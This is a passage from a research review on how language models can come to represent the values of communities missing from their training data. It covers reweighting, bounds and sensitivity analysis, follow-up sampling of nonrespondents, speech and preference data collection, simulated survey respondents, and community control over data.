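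These studies all measured predictions or skills. The limit is tighter for values, because a repeated page contains no new opinions. Training on B's five pages twenty times might teach a model B's vocabulary, but those pages would still contain only five authors' views of the norm.

### Whether weights last in large networks

Byrd and Lipton found a more basic problem, which is that the effect of reweighting can fade during training. They trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the effect had nearly vanished, and networks trained with very different class weights agreed with one another about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

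The likely reason is that a large network can eventually classify every training image correctly. Weights determine which examples take priority when the network can't get them all right, so they no longer matter much once it makes no mistakes on the training data. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, but this took more than 100 passes through the training data, and developers usually stop after three or four.

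L2 regularization, a penalty that keeps a network's internal numbers small, preserved some effect. So did removing examples of one class instead of reducing their weight. Byrd and Lipton suggest that removing examples may be better than weighting when the dataset is large enough.

Later work identified cases in which the weights still have an effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the fading theoretically. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their result shows that weights can still improve a network that trains for a limited number of steps. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that the fading depends on the loss function. The usual loss shrinks exponentially as a network becomes more confident in a correct answer. With a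 loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights keep their effect even in networks that fit all of their data.

Pretraining is probably less vulnerable than image classification. The same opening words can lead to different continuations, so a model can't predict all of them with certainty, and it trains on most of its text only a few times. Weights can therefore still change which continuations it favors when documents conflict. The 12-point gain in mathematics from loss weights alone supports this. The risk seems greater in post-training, where developers may train on a small set of examples many times.

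### Values after reweighting

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether reweighting raters brings a model closer to a public's values. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated models' answers and described themselves. After processing, the dataset contained 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters.

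The researchers set targets for seven traits of American adults, including age, education and religion. Like raking, their method matched each trait separately. They then calculated the chance that each rater would be selected for a citizens' panel of 145 raters that met the targets. Raters from groups that were scarce among the raters had a higher chance. One model, the "soft panel", learned from all the raters, weighted by these chances. Another, the "hard panel", learned only from one panel drawn at random.

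The test used 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the first model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted raters against unweighted raters | 52.0% | 50.6% to 53.4% |
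| One representative panel against unweighted raters | 61.8% | 60.2% to 63.4% |

Weighting helped only slightly, since a win rate of 50 percent would mean no effect. Even this small gain may not come from demographics alone. The weighted model counted each rater equally before applying the weights, while the unweighted model gave more influence to raters who had made more comparisons.

The panel's much larger advantage is surprising, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted method has the same training goal as the average of all possible panels. Their single panel may have done well by chance. The panel model also trained on each comparison about 20 times, while the others did so only twice. It still ranked first when the researchers shortened its training so that it changed as much as the others had, but even then it would have seen each comparison about 12 times. Byrd and Lipton's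 finding that removing examples works better than weighting them may also be part of the explanation, though nobody has tested this.

The match with the American public was also imperfect. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and the answers were judged by a language model rather than by the people who had voted on the principles. The experiment is still the most direct evidence that reweighting people can move a model's values toward a chosen population. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, balanced examples removed a model's lean under supervised fine-tuning but not reliably under other methods.

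Both experiments changed post-training data. No study appears to have reweighted web text by community during pretraining and then compared the models' values with those communities' values. The only evidence is indirect. For example, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found no convincing sign that multilingual models capture cultural differences in moral judgment better than models trained on one language. Those models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show what reweighting alone would do.

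### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If views are missing not at random, no weight based on observed traits can remove all of the bias, and a single weighted figure suggests more certainty than the data support. Researchers can instead report the range of answers that the data allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which begins by assuming nothing about the missing people. The lowest possible figure treats all of them as rejecting the norm, and the highest treats all of them as endorsing it. If f is the share of the population in the data and m is the share of those people who endorse the norm, then

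f × m ≤ true support ≤ f × m + (1 − f).

The range is as wide as the missing share of the population. In the two-group example, only 3.4 percent of people publish, so the range covers almost every possible value. Assumptions can narrow it, and adding them one at a time shows how much each one narrows the range.

| Assumptions | Possible support in the whole population |
|---|---|
| None | 1% to 98% |
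| A's authors are typical of A | 32% to 52% |
| A's authors are typical of A, and B's authors endorse the norm no more often than B as a whole | 47% to 52% |
| A's authors are typical of A, and B's authors are typical of B | 47% |

The last row is ordinary weighting. Its answer is the most precise, but it is the only wrong one, since true support is 50 percent. The third row requires assuming only the direction of the difference between B's authors and its silent members. A researcher might be able to defend that assumption from knowledge of the community, for instance if its traditional members avoid the internet.

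A sensitivity analysis asks how large the difference would have to be to change a conclusion. Let k be the rate at which B's endorsers publish divided by the rate at which its rejecters do. The odds of endorsement among B's authors are 75 to 25, or 3, and

true odds in B = 3/k.

| Value of k | Support in B | Support in the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 44% |
| 1 | 75% | 47% |
| 1/2 | 86% | 49% |
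| 1/3 | 90% | 50% |
| 1/5 | 94% | 51% |

A researcher could then report that most people reject the norm unless people in B who endorse it publish at most a third as often as those who reject it. Readers who know B can judge whether such a gap is plausible, which they couldn't do from the 47 percent figure alone.

A developer could apply the same idea to a model by training several small versions, each on text weighted according to a different assumption about the missing views. If all the versions gave the same advice about parents and homes, the missing text would matter little for that question. If their advice differed, the developer would have a reason to make the model describe both positions instead of presenting one as normal.

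Someone has to choose the range of assumptions, and a developer could choose a narrow one to make a model look representative. But ordinary weighting also relies on an unstated assumption that k is 1. Confidence intervals like those of Sana and colleagues cover chance variation, not the views of people who never became raters. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients missing from their records, and *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) proposes a bound for that case. For a language model, a believable range for k would have to come from outside the corpus, for example from a survey that asks people both what they think and whether they post.

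## Collecting data from absent groups

Reweighting a group's published text cannot recover a view that is missing from it, so someone has to ask the people who didn't publish. Survey statisticians have a method for doing this by asking only a sample of them, but most projects that collect data for AI have instead relied on volunteers or paid online workers.

### Following up a random subsample

In *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (2004), an excerpt from a 1946 paper, Hansen and Hurwitz consider a survey that starts with cheap mail questionnaires and then sends interviewers to some of the people who didn't reply. They work out how many questionnaires and interviews would give the required precision at the lowest cost.

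Suppose researchers mail a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen people and 400 reply. The researchers then pick 200 of the other 600 at random and visit them at home. Each interview counts three times, because it stands for three people who didn't reply:

estimate = (400 × mean of replies + 600 × mean of interviews) / 1,000.

If all 200 answer, the estimate has no nonresponse bias, however much they differ from the people who replied by mail. The method works even when data are missing not at random, because the people to visit are chosen at random. The estimate is somewhat less precise than it would be with 600 interviews.

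In the two-group example, weighting left the estimate at 47 percent because only 75 percent of B's authors endorse the norm, compared with 90 percent of B as a whole. Take the version in which everyone in A publishes and a quarter of B does. A researcher interviews 400 randomly chosen members of B who don't publish and finds that 95 percent endorse the norm. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/400), or about one percentage point. The estimates are then

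- support in B: 0.25 × 75 + 0.75 × 95 = 90 percent
- support in the whole population: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50 percent

which is the true figure. If only 1 percent of B published, as in the original version, the interviews would find about 90 percent instead of 95, and the overall estimate would again be 50 percent.

Real follow-ups also miss some people. If everyone who rejected the norm agreed to an interview but only half of those who endorsed it did, support among those interviewed would be 90 percent instead of 95. The overall estimate would be 49 percent, which is still closer to the true figure than the weighted estimate.

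Official surveys have used the method for decades. According to NORC, an American research organization, the Census Bureau mailed questionnaires for its American Community Survey, telephoned households that didn't respond, and then followed up only a subsample of those it still hadn't reached. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes a variant from Canada. The Canadian Social Survey lets people answer online for two weeks before telephone calls begin. In 2022 Statistics Canada phoned only a random 75 percent of those who hadn't answered, and in 2024 only half.

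They also ran simulations with response rates similar to the survey's, in which about 56 percent of people on the call list and 40 percent of the others answered. With suitable weights, phoning fewer people did not visibly increase the bias. But no weighting could remove the bias that remained after phoning everyone, for example when busy people answered less often and held different views.

A corpus doesn't include a list of the people missing from it, so to follow up group B, a researcher would have to start from a census or a sample of addresses and ask people whether they publish online. This is more work than advertising for volunteers, but it stops participants from selecting themselves at the first step. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* makes a similar point about small businesses, which in effect opt in to official surveys. Following up only a random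 subsample of those that don't respond may reduce this self-selection.

### New text and speech

Aya, a project of the research lab Cohere For AI, is among the largest volunteer efforts to write new text for language models. About 3,000 people in 119 countries wrote or edited roughly 204,000 instructions and answers in 65 languages, and the lab released the collection in 2024. The project aimed to help models follow instructions in more languages, not to match the values of the contributors' communities.

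The African projects of 2025 and 2026 have mostly collected speech, which suits communities with strong oral traditions. According to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), the African Next Voices consortium aims to record tens of thousands of hours in up to twenty languages. Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria lead it, with support from the Gates Foundation.

For *AfriVoices-KE*, Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) recorded about 3,000 hours of speech from 4,777 native speakers of Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. They found most contributors through local mobilizers, often respected figures who knew the community. They set quotas for equal numbers of men and women and for at least 15 percent of contributors to come from each of five age groups, the oldest 60 and over. They paid contributors to record themselves on a phone app. Three-quarters of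 the material is unscripted speech in response to questions or pictures, and the team planned to devote 40 percent of the collection to agriculture and food.

For *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), Google Research worked with African universities and community organizations to record 5,021 people describing pictures in 19 languages. Training OpenAI's Whisper on the transcribed recordings cut its word error rate by 58 percent, from more than one error per word to about one for every two words.

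Neither project reports testing a model's values, and these recordings alone seem unlikely to change those values much. A woman describing a picture of a market stall gives a model good evidence of how people speak her language, but she probably doesn't mention her views on inheritance. The recordings could have a larger indirect effect by improving speech recognition, which a community could use, if it wanted to, to transcribe its radio debates or interviews with elders. Collectors could also ask a few open questions about family duties alongside the pictures.

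### Preferences from more people

Preference data reflects values more directly, because participants judge a model's answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited the 1,500 people whose ratings Sana and colleagues later reweighted. All were English speakers on the recruitment platform Prolific. Two samples matched the British and American populations on age, ethnicity and gender, and quotas kept any one region from dominating the rest of the sample. The participants talked with 21 models, often about their values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers. They were paid £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 in total.

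Kirk and colleagues simulated what would happen if a small group of participants chose one existing model for everyone, but they did not train a model. Larger representative groups generally chose better than small ones, and all-male groups tended to choose worse for everyone else. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the average person than representative groups of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off.

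Recruiting more varied people helps little if all the answers they can choose from are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, they picked a favorite from four answers, three of which the researchers had written or edited to express different values. People's choices varied widely in every country. When 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, the range of their answers covered only 41 percent of people's preferences. A typical set of four answers from one model had only a 15 percent chance of including any that leaned toward traditional values. A religious person asking for help with grief might therefore see four secular answers and have no way to show what she wanted.

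*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* raised the chance of a traditional answer to 60 percent by prompting one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The researchers then trained models toward particular values, using PRISM's requests and an AI judge to pick the preferred answer. Models trained on PRISM's original answers beat the untrained ones only about half the time. With the more varied answers, most training methods produced win rates of around 70 to 90 percent.

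This may help explain why reweighting PRISM's raters gave Sana and colleagues a win rate of only 52 percent. The two experiments had different targets and judges, so their win rates aren't directly comparable. But reweighting only changes how much each rater's choices count, and those choices reveal little about values if the answers hardly differ in them. Reweighting existing data costs almost nothing, and the varied answers required little more than a new prompt, so a developer could use both before paying for more raters.

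The researchers then collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. A labeling platform recruited the raters for $28 to $90 an hour. A model could learn more about raters' values from this dataset, called Community Alignment, than from PRISM, but the training experiments used the AI judge's choices instead of the raters'.

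Even when people have good answers to choose from, their choices don't reveal the reasons behind them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed what PRISM's participants wrote about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49 percent, but some people meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. Some also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. That distinction matters for absent groups because their members may accept a neutral default as long as the model can also state their own view accurately.

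### Public deliberation

Participants can also write the rules that a model should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. A survey company recruited the participants to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, leaving 275 statements.

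The researchers grouped participants by how they voted and scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2).

Only statements that scored above about 0.72 entered the final list. If groups A and B from the earlier example were the two voting groups, a principle based on their disputed norm would score 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and be left out.

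*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The multiplication softens the objection, since a statement that one group firmly rejects can't pass. But this protects minorities from other people's principles without helping them get their own adopted. This protection also requires them to form a visible group. A community that makes up 1 percent of the population would have about ten members in such a sample, too few to affect the grouping much.

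Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's list and the other using Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested, such as disability. But its answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The likely reason is that participants had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give opinions. People's wishes for a model can evidently differ from their own beliefs, and a developer would have to decide which to represent.

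### Training on survey answers

Survey answers are the most direct way to teach a model a group's values, and they already exist for many groups that publish little. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,362 questions to predict how different groups would answer. This narrowed the gap between the models' predictions and people's answers by up to 46 percent, and the method also worked for groups and surveys left out of the training.

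Training a model on answers from groups it matches poorly can take very little computing. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* compared three models with 63 demographic groups in the United States, Poland and China, then trained each model on answers from the five groups it matched worst. This took fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. In Bielik, a Polish model, it reduced the mismatch by 16.8 percent, and all five groups benefited. But the groups that Bielik matched worst, previously older Americans, were now older Chinese people, and checking only the groups in the training data would have missed this damage.

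Such training can also make groups look more alike than they are. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then had them respond as various people from those countries. Training brought every model's answers closer to the real ones, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but it also reduced the differences between people of different countries. On a measure of those differences, real people scored 37.9, the original models between 17 and 32, and the trained models below 11. The models had moved toward the most common answers, which can improve an average score while erasing the answers of minorities.

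A model that gives different survey answers may still behave as before. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give low ratings to statements expressing one value, such as achievement or security. They showed the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For several values, the models' judgments shifted in the expected direction, by an average of 5 to 18 points on the researchers' scale, depending on the model. For conformity, no model's judgments shifted in the expected direction, although the survey answers had changed.

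The researchers also found that descriptions of actions carried over to the models' judgments better than descriptions of restraint or deference. This could be a problem for communities whose norms emphasize obedience to parents or respect for elders. The ratings were artificial, though, and nobody has shown the same pattern with a real community's answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* adds a related warning. Zhang and colleagues estimated how strong an intervention each of ten values would need in two small models. They found that prompts were enough for most values, but classed tradition in one model as needing changes to pretraining.

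### Who still doesn't take part

Participants in nearly all these projects selected themselves to some degree. Smaller speech collections often began with whoever was easiest to reach. *AfriBED* (2026) drew on computing students at the University of Zambia. For *NaijaS2ST* (2026), coordinators at Nigerian universities recruited people in their own cities, mostly from their university, community, family or friends. *TutlAit v1* (2026) advertised on LinkedIn and Instagram for speakers of Tamazight, a group of Berber languages, and asked them to register with an email address. These methods may work well for getting clear recordings, but they repeat several of the web's biases.

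A quota for each country doesn't make the sample representative within that country. Suppose a fifth of a country's adults are urban graduates, 30 percent of whom endorse a norm, compared with 70 percent of everyone else. True support is 62 percent. If urban graduates fill four-fifths of the country's places in the sample, measured support is 38 percent. Weighting by education could correct this if the other participants were typical of people without degrees.

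Paid online panels leave out people who are offline and attract people who know AI well. Only 10 percent of PRISM's participants were completely unfamiliar with language models. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such participants had given unusable answers in trials. A survey they cite found that about four in ten Americans had not heard of ChatGPT in March 2023. *Pushback in a Haystack* adds that many Prolific workers have experience judging AI systems and an incentive to pay close attention, so they may not behave like ordinary users.

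The Kenyan project still had difficulties despite using quotas, pay and trusted local recruiters. The app often failed on older budget phones, and weak rural networks interrupted uploads. People over 50 remained underrepresented, as did women in some areas. Many participants were uneasy about giving their ID and phone numbers. Lending people a phone or sending an interviewer would solve the problem with older phones, but distrust can be related to the views that researchers want to measure.

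### Simulated respondents

Some researchers avoid recruitment by asking a language model to answer as members of a group would. In statistical terms, this is imputation, which means replacing a missing value with a predicted one. The prediction can only be as good as the information behind it, much of which comes from the corpus that lacks the group's text.

If a model learned about B only from B's pages, 75 percent of the B members it simulated would endorse the norm, and the estimate for the whole population would be 47 percent, as with weighting. Simulating 10,000 members of B would reduce the standard error for B to less than half a percentage point, but the estimate would still be wrong.

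Models can also predict individuals fairly well while misrepresenting the population. A model that guessed the most common answer in each group would be right about the 60 percent of A who reject the norm and the 90 percent of B who endorse it, or 66 percent of everyone. But its guesses would put support for the norm at 20 percent, when the actual figure is 50 percent.

Rojin Ziaei tested both kinds of accuracy in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, using six World Values Survey questions and 12 countries. Each model received a short description of a real respondent, including broad indications of the person's values, and predicted that person's answer. The last column of the table divides the spread of the predicted answers by the spread of the actual answers, so 1 is ideal.

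| Method | Correct answers | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 52.6% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B before post-training | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 70B, a post-trained version of that Llama model | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B after training on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |
| Most common answer in each country | 63.2% | 0 |

No model was as accurate as giving each country's most common answer, although that method had the advantage of using the test data. Training on survey answers made Tulu more accurate but reduced the spread of its answers. For Nigeria, the trained model kept only 11 percent of the spread in real answers, so its simulated Nigerians nearly all agreed on questions that divide real Nigerians. For Western countries, it kept 70 to 87 percent. Making its word choice more random hardly changed this.

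Ziaei also cites Krsteski and colleagues (2026), who found that purely simulated samples biased population estimates by 24 to 86 percent and recommend correcting such samples with real people's answers. The best result comes from Park and colleagues (2024), who gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with the people it would simulate. The model reproduced their survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But this method requires long interviews, so it can't replace recruiting people from an absent group.

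### When a community prefers to be absent

Follow-up sampling is based on the assumption that missing data should be collected. That is reasonable for a farmer who has no internet connection and would gladly answer questions, but harder to defend for a community that has decided to keep its speech from AI developers. If a recruiter pays individual members to take part anyway, the model may become more accurate, but the recruiter has overridden the community's decision.

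One argument for collecting the data is that the model will otherwise still learn about the community from outsiders' descriptions, and the community's own members may ask it for advice. Leaders who refuse may also not represent everyone. A young woman who disagrees with them about marriage, for example, has an interest in being heard, and a collective veto would prevent that.

The opposing argument is that the community has authority over the data, and that a better model does not compensate it for losing that authority. Kukutai's objection to individual consent applies here, because answers from a few hundred members are used to draw conclusions about the rest of the community. The CARE principles would also require that the community benefit, and a more accurate product for a company may not count as a benefit to the community.

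The strength of each argument depends partly on the kind of data. A person's opinion about inheritance seems to be hers to share, while a funeral song or a genealogy may belong to a family or a tribe. A survey can collect opinions without recording songs or genealogies. But others can use statistics about a group against it, as a government might when looking for signs of disloyalty, so a developer should not assume that collecting only percentages prevents harm.

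Accepting refusals may reduce accuracy less than developers fear. If 10 percent of B declined all contact, they would make up 2 percent of the whole population. Even with no assumptions about their views, the range of possible support would be only two percentage points wide for the whole population and ten for B alone. A developer could report the range for B instead of guessing.

Several projects leave some control with contributors or local institutions. WAXAL's African partners led the collection and kept ownership of the data. *TutlAit v1* let volunteers request deletion at any time. *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech collection, describes safeguards against voice cloning and biometric profiling. *WaxalNet* (2026), which builds on WAXAL, attaches guidelines to its models that prohibit uses such as surveillance.

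Releasing data openly limits how much control these arrangements can give communities. WAXAL's license allows anyone who gives credit to use the recordings for any purpose, including commercial ones, so the owners cannot withdraw permission from a company whose use they dislike. Deleting a recording from TutlAit's collection wouldn't remove copies that others had already downloaded. Te Hiku Media's license gives a community more control by restricting access and forbidding particular uses, but fewer researchers can then build on the data.

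A community could also keep all its data and offer only a test. It would survey its members, put the same questions to a developer's model, and tell the developer how far the model was from the community's views by returning a score, without releasing any answers. The community could stop at any time. Repeated scores would reveal some of the answers, so the community would have to limit the number of tests.

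If a community doesn't want even that, a model could say that it lacks reliable information about the community's views and suggest asking members or reading what the community has published. Current training and testing methods discourage such answers. PRISM's participants gave lower ratings to refusals, so a model trained on their preferences would learn to avoid refusing. The poll comparison that Huang and colleagues used also scored a model as less representative when it declined to answer. Developers would need to score an honest "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer.

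Admitting ignorance works only when someone asks about the community. It does nothing to correct the model's default answers.
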